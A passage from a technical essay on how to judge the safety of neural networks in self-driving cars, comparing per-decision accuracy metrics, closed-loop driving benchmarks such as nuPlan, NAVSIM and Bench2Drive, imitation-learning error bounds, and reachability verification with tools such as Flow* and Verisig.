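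A harmless error can also be a symptom of a dangerous weakness. At 25 mph, the car stopped in time after an error that began 45 metres from the obstacle, but crashed after one that began at 40 metres. An engineer who dismissed the first error because nothing happened could miss the danger of the second. The later version of *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* argues for concentrating on errors that can make the system fail, especially where computing resources are scarce, because making a network robust to every small change in pixels takes effort. This is a fair way to prioritise repairs, but it does not justify discarding the record of harmless errors, since the next version of the vehicle may have different brakes or no radar.

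### Weighing errors by their consequences

Some researchers keep the error count but give more weight to errors that could cause a crash. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe misdetections from unsafe ones. An error is unsafe if the detector places an object's nearest surface too far away by more than a set margin. The measure leaves out objects hidden behind others and keeps those that matter to a car planning its path.

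*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates each perception error by how hard it would make the car work to avoid a collision. Engineers can calculate this from recorded data before they have a complete driving system. The paper acknowledges the drawback that a recording gives no feedback. In a closed loop, the planner may correct its path a moment later and make up for the error.

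Volk and colleagues built their metric around RSS. They predict where each object and the car will be over the time the car needs to brake, plus 10 per cent. If a missed object would come closer than the RSS safe distance in that time, they treat the miss as safety-critical. They then estimate the speed of the hypothetical impact and multiply the detection score by a factor for the likely injury. The factor is 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and zero when death is likely. Late detections also lower the score.

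They demonstrate it on a scene from KITTI that contains nine objects. The detector found five of them and reported nothing that wasn't there, so its precision, the share of reported objects that were real, was 100 per cent. One of the four it missed was a cyclist in the car's path, and the safety score was zero. (The researchers had raised the speeds in the recording so that a collision was coming.)

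Weighting by danger can also change which detector ranks higher. On KITTI recordings, Faster-RCNN scored higher than YOLOv3 on mean average precision, a standard detection score (0.64 to 0.51), but slightly lower on safety (0.46 to 0.48). On a simulated motorway, a third detector, RRC, found only 4 per cent of the objects, while YOLOv3 found 23 per cent. RRC still got the higher safety score (0.19 to 0.14) because it found more of the objects that the car might hit. Both scores fall in the lowest of the metric's five classes, "insufficient". All three detectors date from 2018 or earlier, so these results don't show how current systems would score.

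*EPSM* (2025) extends the idea to lane markings and combines object and lane errors in a single score. On the accident dataset DeepAccident, this score identified safety-critical errors that conventional scores missed.

Researchers chose all of these weights. Volk and colleagues chose 0.5 for a serious injury to space their categories evenly, and they compare their score with other detection scores, not with crashes. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) validates its measure against the collision rate in closed-loop simulation. This is a good test, and it supports the case for trajectories, because researchers have to look at what the vehicle does to find out whether they have weighted its errors correctly.

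### Acceptable commands and a bad stop

Katz and colleagues object that checks on a network's inputs and outputs cover only the properties a designer thought to specify, and leave out the closed loop. The loop matters, for example, when a car approaches an amber light. Suppose the car is 30 metres from the stop line, travelling at 20 metres per second, with three seconds of amber left. If it brakes at once, it stops in 25 metres, 5 metres short of the line. If it carries on, it crosses the line after 1.5 seconds and has time to clear the junction, so either command is acceptable. But if the controller carries on for half a second and then brakes, the car stops 5 metres past the line, in the path of crossing traffic.

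One objection is that the designer chose a poor check. A better check would compare the distance to the line with the stopping distance, and would reject the command to brake at 20 metres. The example therefore shows that some conditions on single outputs are too weak, but not that all of them are.

 

Deriving the stronger condition requires knowing the car's speed, its brakes and the position of the line, none of which is a fact about the network. The designer has to start with what the vehicle must not do and work back to what each command must satisfy, as Seshia and colleagues recommend in their later paper. The premise about combined outputs therefore supports putting the system-level requirement first, but it allows checks on single outputs afterwards.

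### What counts as an object

The plan depends on engineers being able to write the end-to-end requirement. "Keep a minimum distance from any object" avoids the need to define "pedestrian", but engineers must still define "object". The definition has to account for the leaves, puddles and flattened cardboard that cars drive over, and for a plastic bag drifting across a motorway, which should not make a car brake hard.

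A simulator mostly removes the difficulty. For the car that brakes for cows, Dreossi and colleagues required that the distance between the car and the cow stay above zero. The simulator stores both positions as numbers, so the requirement does not depend on what a cow looks like. Someone still has to list the things the car must avoid, but describing them by size, mass and position is much easier than defining them in pixels.

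On a real road, nobody has such a list of positions. To check whether a car kept 2 metres from every pedestrian, engineers have to get the pedestrians' positions from sensors and perception software or from people labelling the recordings. The evidence can therefore contain perception errors too. Collisions are easier to check than distances, because they usually leave evidence that does not depend on the classifier.

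The minimum distance is also a choice. Dreossi and his colleagues use 5 metres, 2 metres and zero in different places in their papers on the emergency braking system. These values are illustrations, so varying them is fine, but a car that always had to stay at least 5 metres from the vehicle ahead could not join an ordinary traffic queue.

Checking the requirement also takes a model of the vehicle's surroundings. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list every relevant variable in city traffic. If the model lets other road users do anything, verification reports too many crashes that would never happen. If it assigns probabilities to their behaviour, the result is uncertain because those probabilities are estimates. Engineers can write an end-to-end requirement more easily than they can define a pedestrian, but a proof that a vehicle meets the requirement is only as reliable as the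 model it uses.

### New brakes, and a crash with two causes

A safety result for the whole vehicle stops being valid when any part of the vehicle changes. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the toy car could miss 17 frames and still stop in time. With brakes that manage only 6, it needs just over 33 metres to stop and can miss only 13 frames. After 17 missed frames it hits the obstacle at about 34 km/h, although the detector is as accurate as before.

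A defender of trajectory safety can answer that the verdict should lapse because the car has become less safe. That is right, but it would take a lot of work. Companies often update planning software, and a supplier may sell one detector to several carmakers that use different brakes. Each combination of detector, software and brakes would need its own verdict.

Engineers usually limit this rechecking with compositional verification. They check each component against its own specification and show that the specifications together guarantee the system's requirement. After a change of brakes, they need to recheck only the brakes and how the parts fit together. But this requires a specification for each component, and the argument began from the claim that nobody can write one for perception. Seshia and colleagues call this a particularly vexing challenge, and they again propose deriving partial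 constraints from the system's requirement. For the toy car, a detector that always finds the obstacle by the time it is 34 metres away is good enough for either set of brakes, so it needs no new check when the brakes change.

Engineers also can't tell from a failed trajectory which part to repair. The 2017 paper by Seshia and colleagues suggests borrowing methods that formal verification uses to trace failures, including counterfactual reasoning, which means checking whether the failure would still have happened if one part had behaved differently. Dreossi and colleagues did this when they moved the car in the picture and the crash disappeared. Their simulation with a perfect classifier is similar, since a crash that still happens there needs a repair outside the classifier.

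Counterfactuals are less decisive when a crash has two causes. The toy car that missed 18 frames began braking 24 metres from the obstacle and hit it. One more correct label would have prevented the crash, but so would brakes about 5 per cent stronger. Engineers can choose between these repairs based on cost, and those who choose to improve the detector will need to know which frames it missed, including those where the miss was harmless.

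## The case for accuracy: errors that build up, and what driving tests have measured

Tests of single outputs tell engineers directly which frames a network got wrong. They also show in which situations it does badly.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) compared the choices of three existing networks with those of human drivers in real dashboard video. The networks chose whether to accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right. The best one matched the driver 83 per cent of the time. It reached 90 per cent when the driver was going straight but only 51 per cent in turns, so an engineer would know to work on turns.

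Per-decision tests are also fast and repeatable. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluating one model in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, takes hours, and the results vary a lot from run to run. Tests on recordings are orders of magnitude faster and give nearly the same result every time, which helps engineers tell whether a small change was an improvement. The recordings come from real cameras on real roads, and the test puts nobody at risk.

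A detector's accuracy doesn't depend on the rest of the vehicle, so a supplier can measure it before the car exists. Codevilla and colleagues call testing perception separately "extremely fruitful", but add that it works only for modular systems, because a network that maps images directly to steering has no separate perception output to test.

Accuracy can also be a good guide to progress. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research on networks of a single design, trained with increasing amounts of data and computing power. A power law related the networks' error on recordings to their failure rate in closed-loop driving. The relationship did not hold when the researchers compared different designs.

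These advantages matter little if a network with a low error rate can still drive badly, so defenders of accuracy need to know when a low error rate guarantees a good trajectory.

### How one mistake leads to others

Imitation learning trains a network to copy an expert, as NVIDIA did with its recordings of human drivers. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a limit on how badly such a network can perform. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates this result and builds on it.

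Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, and each step has a cost between 0 (nothing wrong) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the probability that the network's action differs from the expert's, measured in the states that the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost of a drive, then:

J(network) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The T² comes from multiplying the probability of a first mistake by the number of steps it can affect. As long as the network has copied every action correctly, it is still in states that the expert visits, where its error rate is ε. The probability that it departs from the expert within T steps is therefore at most Tε. After that, the car may be in a position that never occurred in training, where ε gives no information about the network's behaviour. In the worst case, every remaining step has a cost of 1. At most T steps remain, so multiplying Tε by T gives T²ε.

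With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100. That is also the highest possible cost over 100 steps, so the bound gives no guarantee for a network that is 99 per cent accurate. If each mistake added 1 to the cost and did not affect later steps, the expected cost would be Tε, or 1.

The bound is a worst case, but errors also build up under milder assumptions. Suppose the network makes independent mistakes 1 per cent of the time and never recovers from the first. On average, about 37 of the 100 steps go wrong. The error rate would have to be 1 in 10,000 to bring the bound down to a single bad step.

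### Training on the network's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It has five steps:

1. Record the expert driving, and train a network to copy the expert's actions.
2. Let the network drive, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, and train a new network on the whole collection.
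5. Repeat from step 2, then keep whichever network does best in validation.

The network now learns what to do when the car is too far left, because the car has been there and the expert has supplied the correction. NVIDIA's shifted camera images served a similar purpose, but the engineers had to guess which positions the car would get into.

The guarantee for DAgger depends on a quantity u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With enough rounds of training and enough data in each, one of the networks satisfies:

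J(network) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant.

ε is the lowest average error that any one network of the chosen type could achieve on all the collected states. If no such network can copy the expert well in those states, ε stays large and the guarantee is weak. But for a fixed u, the cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². If u is 5, uTε in the example above is 5 instead of 100.

Whether u is small depends on the situation. In the braking example, a detector can miss the obstacle at 60 metres without causing a crash, because an expert who takes over at 58 metres still stops in time. If it misses the obstacle in every frame up to and including the one at 26 metres, even an expert can't prevent the crash. When mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound grows with T² again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) concludes that in the worst case DAgger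 cannot improve on copying the expert's recordings.

DAgger still measures the accuracy of each decision, but in the states the network itself reaches rather than the expert's. This turns a weak guarantee into a useful one if the car can recover from mistakes. Collecting those states on a public road would mean letting the network drive while it still drives poorly, so Ross and colleagues let the expert make some of the decisions in early rounds. They tested the method on steering in a racing game.

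### Loops that shrink errors and loops that magnify them

A simple equation shows how much depends on the plant. Suppose a car should follow the centre of its lane, and e(k) is its distance from the centre after k steps. At each step, the car's existing deviation is multiplied by a, and the network's latest decision adds an error δ:

e(k+1) = a·e(k) + δ.

If the car starts in the centre and a is not 1, its deviation after k steps is δ(1 − aᵏ)/(1 − a). If δ is 1 millimetre and a = 0.9, the deviation stays below 10δ, or 1 centimetre, however long the drive. With the same δ and a = 1, the errors add up to 10 centimetres after 100 steps. With a = 1.1, the deviation after 100 steps is about 138,000δ, or 138 metres, so the car would have left the road long before.

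The error in each decision is the same in all three cases. Engineers call a loop contracting if it shrinks deviations, as the one with a = 0.9 does. In such a loop, a limit on the error in each decision also limits how far the whole trajectory can deviate. But the limit on error has to hold in every state the car reaches. A low average error is not enough, because one very large error could put the car off the road at once.

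The value of *a* depends on the controller as well as the plant. Suppose the plant on its own shrinks any deviation by a tenth at each step, and the expert does nothing. A network also does nothing in the centre of the lane, but away from the centre it steers outwards by a fifth of the deviation, so the combined loop has *a* = 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. This network makes no errors on recordings of the expert, who is always in the centre, but once a gust of wind pushes the car off centre on the road, the deviation grows by a tenth at each step.

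*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this kind of failure can be unavoidable when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. The bound based on ε is little help in that case, because a network's steering angle will almost never exactly equal the expert's and so, under a strict count, is an error nearly every time. For discrete actions, such as moves in chess, the paper cites the finding in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that a suitable training objective can sometimes stop errors from growing with the length of the task.

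Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems with continuous actions in which the plant is contracting, both alone and under the expert's control. They consider networks whose output changes smoothly with the input and is either deterministic or has random noise with the same distribution in every state. If such a network learns only from the expert's recordings, its error when it takes control can exceed its error on those recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

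The proof uses two possible plants, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own plant stable but would destabilise the other, and the recordings aren't enough to tell which plant the network will control. Applying no control would be safe with either plant but would copy the expert poorly. Any network that copies the expert well destabilises one of the two plants. In a simulation of such a problem, applying no control gave larger errors at first but eventually did better than every trained network.

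Several methods can avoid the problem. With action chunking, a network carries out a short sequence of actions, for example four or eight, before it reacts to the state again. This improved results in the simulation. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by a more complex random process, also improved results there. Ordinary imitation also works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of states.

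The researchers built these worst cases to make imitation fail. The cases show that accuracy on the expert's recordings doesn't guarantee that imitation will succeed, but it takes measurements to find out how often real driving networks fail in this way.

### Steering error and finished trips

In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues made one of the first careful comparisons of steering accuracy and driving performance. They trained 45 networks to steer a car through towns in CARLA, varying the training data, network size and training method. An automated expert controlled the throttle and brakes. At several stages of training, they compared each network's steering error on recordings with the share of 25 trips it completed in a town and weather that were not in its training data. They left out the half of the results with the largest steering errors.

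The average squared steering error, measured on images from a forward-facing camera, was a poor predictor of the share of completed trips. The absolute correlation between them was only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Two networks had similar average errors on recordings, yet one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed had made a large steering error in a turn, but the error was too brief to affect the average much.

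Changing the test images helped more than changing the formula. The correlation rose to 0.54 with recordings in which the steering had been disturbed so that the expert had to correct it. Adding cameras that pointed 30 degrees to each side raised it to 0.77. Both changes add views that a car sees when it is slightly off course, which the imitation bounds suggest engineers should examine.

With the forward camera alone, the best formula reached 0.65. It sorted steering commands into left, straight and right, and counted how often the network's command fell in the wrong group. Giving more weight to errors at high speed did not help, nor did adding up errors over consecutive frames.

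Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison in CARLA with longer routes, more towns and more measures of driving quality. They found even weaker correlations between error and driving quality. They then gave more weight to errors in situations where the network was uncertain. They estimated uncertainty by running the network several times on the same input, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measuring how much its outputs varied. The weighted error's correlation with driving quality was more than 13 per cent higher than that of earlier measures. The gain was even greater on a small remote-controlled car driven on real pavements.

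### When the better match is the worse driver

Modern planners usually output a path for the next few seconds, and the traditional open-loop test measures how far this path is from the one the human driver took. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested this measure using nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving.

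The open-loop score compares the planner's path with the human's over 8 seconds. For the closed-loop score, the planner drives in a 15-second simulation. It loses points for slow progress, discomfort and near misses, and a collision that is its fault usually reduces the score to zero. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The planners received a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users, so perception errors did not affect the scores.

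| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with a learned correction | 84 | 92 |

IDM is a formula, more than twenty years old, for following the car in front at a safe distance. It matched the human drivers worst but drove better than any of the purely learned planners. PDM-Open matched the human drivers best, although it was given only its own recent motion and the centre line of its route, with no information about other cars.

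PDM-Hybrid shows the flaw in the open-loop score most clearly. It starts with the path from PDM-Closed and uses a network to adjust only the points more than 2 seconds ahead. The simulated car steers by the first 2 seconds of each path, so it drives exactly as it would with PDM-Closed, yet the open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84. When the network could adjust the first 2 seconds as well, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the closed-loop score fell to 58.

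One cause of the mismatch is that a safe path can differ from the one the human drove. In one scene, IDM took a different lane from the human and stayed on the road throughout, but got a low open-loop score. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane, but its small errors accumulated until it left the road.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the nuPlan benchmark, warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage because the simulated traffic uses a similar formula. That can't fully explain IDM's results, because it still scored 76 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements, compared with 73 for PlanCNN and 50 for PDM-Open. Replayed traffic is also unrealistic, though, because it can't react to the car being tested.

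This evidence counts against one kind of per-decision measure, the distance from a single human's path over a long period. Dauner and colleagues suggest measuring similarity to the human only over the first 2 seconds or so. Their result does not rule out other ways of scoring each decision.

### Scoring a plan by where it leads

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced one such alternative. The planner receives real camera and lidar data from a single moment and outputs a path for the next 4 seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for each scene is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, and comfort. It is halved if the car hits a static object, and set to zero if the car leaves the road or causes a collision with another road user.

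*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes this as an open-loop test because the planner gets no feedback during those 4 seconds. The test scores one decision at a time, but a path no longer has to resemble the human's to count as right.

The choice of scenes also affected the scores. On ordinary recordings, a car that kept its speed and direction scored 79 per cent, while human drivers scored 91. After the benchmark's designers removed scenes that were too easy or had labelling errors, the same car scored 22 per cent and the humans 95.

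A NAVSIM scene still begins where a human driver put the car. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) added a second stage to test recovery in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. Before the test, they use the recordings to generate images of what the cameras would see from up to 2 metres to either side of the human's path and at various distances along it. The planner first outputs a path from the real images, then plans again from the generated ones. The views closest to where its first path ended count most towards the second-stage score. The final score is the product of the two stages' scores.

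Cao and colleagues compared several measures with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 83 planners. Distance from the human's path barely correlated with that score. Scoring a single plan by its simulated results accounted for most of the improvement, with a correlation of 0.83, and adding the second stage, a recovery test, raised this to 0.89. The planners received exact positions, so the correlations don't cover perception errors, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that the scores predict driving on real roads.

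The two-stage test needs about 13 plans for each scenario, while the closed-loop simulation needs 80. Generating the extra images takes one to two hours per scene, but engineers can reuse them for every planner.

The generated images also allow a direct test of whether networks do worse away from the expert's path. An older camera-based planner scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on generated copies of the same views, so using generated images barely lowered its score. It scored 44.2 from the displaced positions, and Cao and colleagues attribute most of this drop to the unfamiliar positions.

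Scores on the original NAVSIM test are now close to the ceiling. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a score of 94.6 for its planner, DrivoR, almost level with the human drivers' 95. On the harder two-stage leaderboard, DrivoR's score was 54.5 in March 2026. The highest score was 56.6, for PDM-Closed, which receives exact positions instead of camera images. The harder test also has different scenes and more rules, so the recovery stage accounts for only part of the drop in DrivoR's score.

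### What the best offline scores leave out

Wang and colleagues compared NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a fully closed-loop test on 220 short routes in CARLA. Bench2Drive's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.7 for running a red light. Eight systems had complete results on both tests.

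The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Distance from the human's path, tested on seven systems, showed no significant correlation. Eight systems are a small sample, but the result agrees with what Cao and colleagues found using far more planners and a different simulator.

The parts of the NAVSIM score varied in how well they predicted the driving score. Progress along the route had a rank correlation of 0.83 with it, staying on the road 0.71, and avoiding collisions only 0.45. The last correlation was low partly because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, which left little difference to compare. Progress also had a built-in advantage as a predictor, because the driving score rewards it.

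SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM collision score of the eight systems but came fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, since Bench2Drive can penalise slow driving, but their data fit that explanation poorly. Two of the systems that beat SafeDrive in Bench2Drive had made less progress than it did in NAVSIM. The version of Bench2Drive's scoring that Wang and colleagues used also reports slow driving separately, without deducting it from the driving score.

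The larger problem, in a dispute about safety, is that these correlations predict a driving score that gives partial credit for unsafe trajectories. A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes its Bench2Drive route still scores 50 per cent for that route, although it fails under trajectory safety. An offline measure can therefore predict the driving score well and still be a poor guide to collisions. The system with the highest driving score of the eight scored 98.5 out of 100 for avoiding collisions in NAVSIM, yet it completed only 70 per cent of the Bench2Drive routes without an offence.

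Guan and colleagues recommend reporting at least one score from real recordings and one from a closed-loop test with traffic that reacts. Newer simulators such as AlpaSim make closed-loop tests more realistic by generating lifelike camera images as the car moves. But a closed-loop benchmark covers only the routes its designers chose, so a car that drove all 220 routes without an offence could still crash on a different route.

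## How hybrid-systems verification proves a claim about every trajectory

A vehicle can start from infinitely many positions and speeds, so test drives can't cover them all. Verification researchers instead compute a set that contains every state the vehicle could be in at each moment, then check whether any state in the set is dangerous. To do this, they need an exact mathematical description of the vehicle, usually a hybrid system.

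### The braking car written out in full

Ivanov and colleagues define a hybrid system by eight components:

- X, the set of states. Each state consists of one mode, from a finite list, and a value for every continuous variable.
- X₀, the permitted starting states.
- F, the flow in each mode, meaning the differential equations that the continuous variables obey there.
- E, the possible switches between modes.
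- I, an invariant for each mode, which is a condition that holds as long as the system is in that mode.
- G, a guard for each switch, which is the condition under which the system can make it.
- R, a reset for each switch, which can give variables new values at that moment.
- An observation function, which turns the state into the measurements that the controller receives.

(Control engineers also use "invariant" for a set of states that the closed loop never leaves, so "mode invariant" is a clearer name for the condition in this list.)

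The toy car has brakes that latch and a detector that runs ten times a second. Its continuous variables are the gap d, the speed v and a clock c that measures the time since the last frame. A prime marks a rate of change.

| Mode | Flow | Mode invariant | Guards and resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | d′ = −v, v′ = 0, c′ = 1 | c ≤ 0.1 | If c = 0.1 and the detector reports an obstacle, switch to braking. If c = 0.1 and it does not, set c to 0 and keep cruising. |
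| Braking | d′ = −v, v′ = −8, c′ = 0 | v ≥ 0 | If v = 0, switch to stopped. |
| Stopped | d′ = 0, v′ = 0, c′ = 0 | None | None |

A guard allows a switch, while the mode invariant can force one. The car can't keep cruising once the clock reaches 0.1 seconds, so it has to make one of the two switches. Without a stopped mode, the braking equations would make the speed negative and the car would move backwards. The unsafe set contains every state in which d is zero or less.

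### Covering every state the car could be in

The reachable set at a given time contains every state that the closed loop can be in at that time, from any permitted start. In the earlier braking example, suppose engineers know only that the detector reports the obstacle no later than 26 metres from it. The car then has 18 possible trajectories, one for each frame at which the brakes might come on, and the reachable sets cover them all. The gap stays above zero in all 18, so the car is safe whichever frame the detector gets right first.

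The same reasoning works for infinitely many trajectories. If one of them entered the unsafe set, the state where it entered would also be in the reachable set. So if the two sets share no states, no trajectory enters the unsafe set during the period the reachable set covers.

Researchers can rarely compute the reachable set exactly when the equations are nonlinear. They instead compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and usually some that the car can never be in. If this larger set does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does the true reachable set, so the proof is valid. The over-approximation must not leave out any reachable state, because that state could be a crash.

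If the over-approximation overlaps the unsafe set, the result is inconclusive, because the car may be unable to reach any state in the overlap. Tran and Xiang therefore write that unsafe states "may be reached". Engineers can then compute a tighter over-approximation, or use falsification to search for a real crash.

### One step with intervals

The simplest over-approximation is a box, which gives each variable a lower and an upper bound. Suppose the toy car now has a network that receives the gap and the speed every 0.1 seconds and outputs how hard to brake. The gap is between 59 and 61 metres, and the speed between 19 and 21 metres per second.

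A verification tool first has to bound the network's output over all these inputs, which means proving an input-output property. Suppose it finds that the network always brakes at between 7 and 8 metres per second squared. If a is the braking, the state after one step is:

new d = d − 0.1v + 0.005a

new v = v − 0.1a

The new gap is smallest if the car starts close and fast and brakes gently, at 59 − 2.1 + 0.035 = 56.935 metres. It is largest in the opposite case, at 61 − 1.9 + 0.04 = 59.14 metres. The new speed is between 19 − 0.8 = 18.2 and 21 − 0.7 = 20.3 metres per second. If a tool keeps one decimal place, it has to round the gap's bounds outwards, to 56.9 and 59.2 metres, because with an upper bound of 59.1 the box would leave out some states that the car can reach.

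These bounds describe only the end of the step, but a vehicle could also do something dangerous during it. Flow*, a program for analysing hybrid systems, therefore encloses all the states between one step and the next in a set. Engineers call the chain of these sets a flowpipe. In this example the gap only shrinks, so a range from 56.9 to 61 metres covers the whole step.

A tool would normally repeat this calculation for each step, with new bounds on the network's output each time. But if the output stays between 7 and 8 in every state until the car stops, a single calculation is enough. The longest stop begins at 21 metres per second, with braking of 7, and takes 21²/(2 × 7) = 31.5 metres. The starting gap is 59 metres, so every trajectory from the starting box ends at least 27.5 metres from the obstacle.

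Suppose a cruder tool analyses the same network and can show only that it brakes at between 3 and 8. The worst stop then takes 441/6 = 73.5 metres, more than the 59 metres available, so the proof fails even though the car is as safe as before.

### How the bounds loosen

The box after one step includes combinations of distance and speed that can't occur. To be 56.9 metres from the obstacle, the car must have started at about 21 metres per second, so it is still doing at least 20.2. But the box also pairs that distance with a speed of 18.2. These extra states do no harm in the braking example, where the worst case is always a fast, close car that brakes gently, but they can make the proof fail in a loop where the network corrects its own deviations.

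Suppose a car is up to 1 metre to either side of the centre of its lane, and at each step its network steers back by a tenth of the deviation e. The new deviation is e − 0.1e = 0.9e, so the true range shrinks to 0.9 metres on either side. A tool that keeps only ranges records the deviation as −1 to 1 and the correction as −0.1 to 0.1. Because it doesn't record which correction goes with which deviation, it has to allow for corrections in the wrong direction, and the computed range grows to 1.1 metres on either side. After ten steps, the true range extends 35 centimetres on either side and the computed range extends 2.6 metres.

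Boxes also lose precision when a set of states rotates, a problem called the wrapping effect. If the plant rotates a square set by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. A tool that uses this box as the next starting set will double the area at every such step, even though the true set never grows.

A Taylor model avoids much of this loss because it records how each quantity depends on the starting state. It consists of a polynomial p and an interval I, and represents a function f if f(x) always lies within p(x) + I for the values of x in question. In the lane example, the first correction to a starting deviation x is 0.1x, which leaves 0.9x, and after ten steps the tool gets the right answer of 35 centimetres. In more complex problems, I has to cover whatever the polynomial misses. It can grow from step to step, but researchers have several techniques for keeping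 it small.

Splitting the starting set into pieces also helps, because a polynomial fits a curve more closely over a shorter range. Halving the range typically divides the error of a quadratic approximation by eight. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, warn that a true safety property can be impossible to prove if the starting set is too large. They split the sets by hand in all four systems they studied.

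In one of these, a car with adaptive cruise control has to keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes suddenly. Uncertainty about the starting speed loosened the computed bounds much more than uncertainty about the starting position, although the true reachable sets hardly differed. The researchers split the range of starting positions, but splitting the range of speeds might have worked better.

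The bounds also depend on how many steps the tool has to analyse. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, point out that a proof is harder when the controller updates more often, even though control engineers usually expect frequent updates to improve performance. There are more steps in the same period and error accumulates at each one, so existing methods can verify a smaller part of the state space.

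### How Verisig turns a network into a hybrid system

Flow* works with differential equations, which is not how neural networks are normally written. Verisig rewrites the network in that form so that Flow*, a tool designed for the plant, can analyse the network and the plant together.

Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, then adds the results and a constant to get a number z. It then applies an activation function to z. Verisig requires this function to be either the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, or the similar hyperbolic tangent.

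The slope of the sigmoid at any point is σ(1 − σ). Now suppose a quantity g starts at 0.5 and changes according to:

g′ = z·g(1 − g)

At time t, g equals σ(tz), so at t = 1 it is exactly σ(z). A program that solves differential equations can therefore evaluate a neuron by solving this equation over one unit of artificial time. The equation is only mildly nonlinear (quadratic in g), so approximations of its solution tend to be accurate.

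Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the conversion with a network that has two inputs, two neurons and one output. The first input is between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2. The corresponding hybrid system has three modes:

1. The first mode lasts no time. On leaving it, the system computes each neuron's z and sets each g to 0.5. For the first neuron, z is 0.3 times the first input plus 0.2 times the second plus 0.1, so it lies between 0.9 and 1.4. The second neuron has weights of 0.1 and 0.5 and a constant of 0.2, so its z lies between 0.9 and 1.5.
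2. In the second mode, both neurons follow their equations until the artificial clock reaches 1. The first neuron's g ends between about 0.71 and 0.80, and the second's between about 0.71 and 0.82.
3. On entering the third mode, the system computes the output, which is three times the first g plus five times the second. It lies between about 5.69 and 6.49.

All the weights in this network are positive, so anyone can check the result by running it on the smallest inputs and then the largest. Real networks have negative weights too, so other inputs may produce the extreme outputs, and the tool has to compute the set.

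Larger networks follow the same pattern, with a mode for each layer. A network of L layers with N neurons in each becomes a hybrid system with L + 1 modes and about 2N continuous variables, since each layer reuses the variables of the one before. The conversion adds no error, so the reachable set of the output variable is exactly the set of outputs the network can produce. Any overestimate comes from the program that computes the reachable set.

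The last stage joins the network to the plant. At each control step, the plant's clock stops and the plant's measurements enter the network's first mode. The system runs through the layers, passes the output to the plant as its next command, and restarts the clock. Network and plant now form one hybrid system, and an existing tool can compute its reachable set. Because no physical time passes while the network's modes run, the model assumes that the network responds instantly.

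The two candidates for this tool were dReach and Flow*. dReach is guaranteed to reach an answer if engineers accept a small tolerance, as explained below. Flow* has no such guarantee but can handle more variables, so Ivanov and colleagues used it, and it worked on networks with a few hundred neurons in each layer.

Solving an equation for each neuron is slow, so in 2021 Ivanov and colleagues instead built a Taylor model of each neuron directly and combined the models layer by layer. In one example, z ranges from about 0.09 to 0.28, and over that range a quadratic matches the sigmoid to within 0.00002. The new version was roughly ten times faster on most problems, with bounds at least as tight. In the cruise control problem, each piece of the starting set took about 25 minutes instead of more than nine hours.

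Neither version handles the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU is arguably the most common activation function, and suggest approximating it with a smooth function that Verisig could analyse.

### An underpowered car and a drone

Ivanov and colleagues first tried Verisig on Mountain Car. If p is the car's position, v its speed and u the network's command, between −1 and 1, each step is:

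new p = p + v

new v = v + 0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3p)

The engine can change the car's speed by at most 0.0015 per step, while the slope can change it by up to 0.0025, so the car has to go up the opposite hill first to gain momentum. The simulation limits the car's position and speed, and the model changes mode when the car reaches one of these limits.
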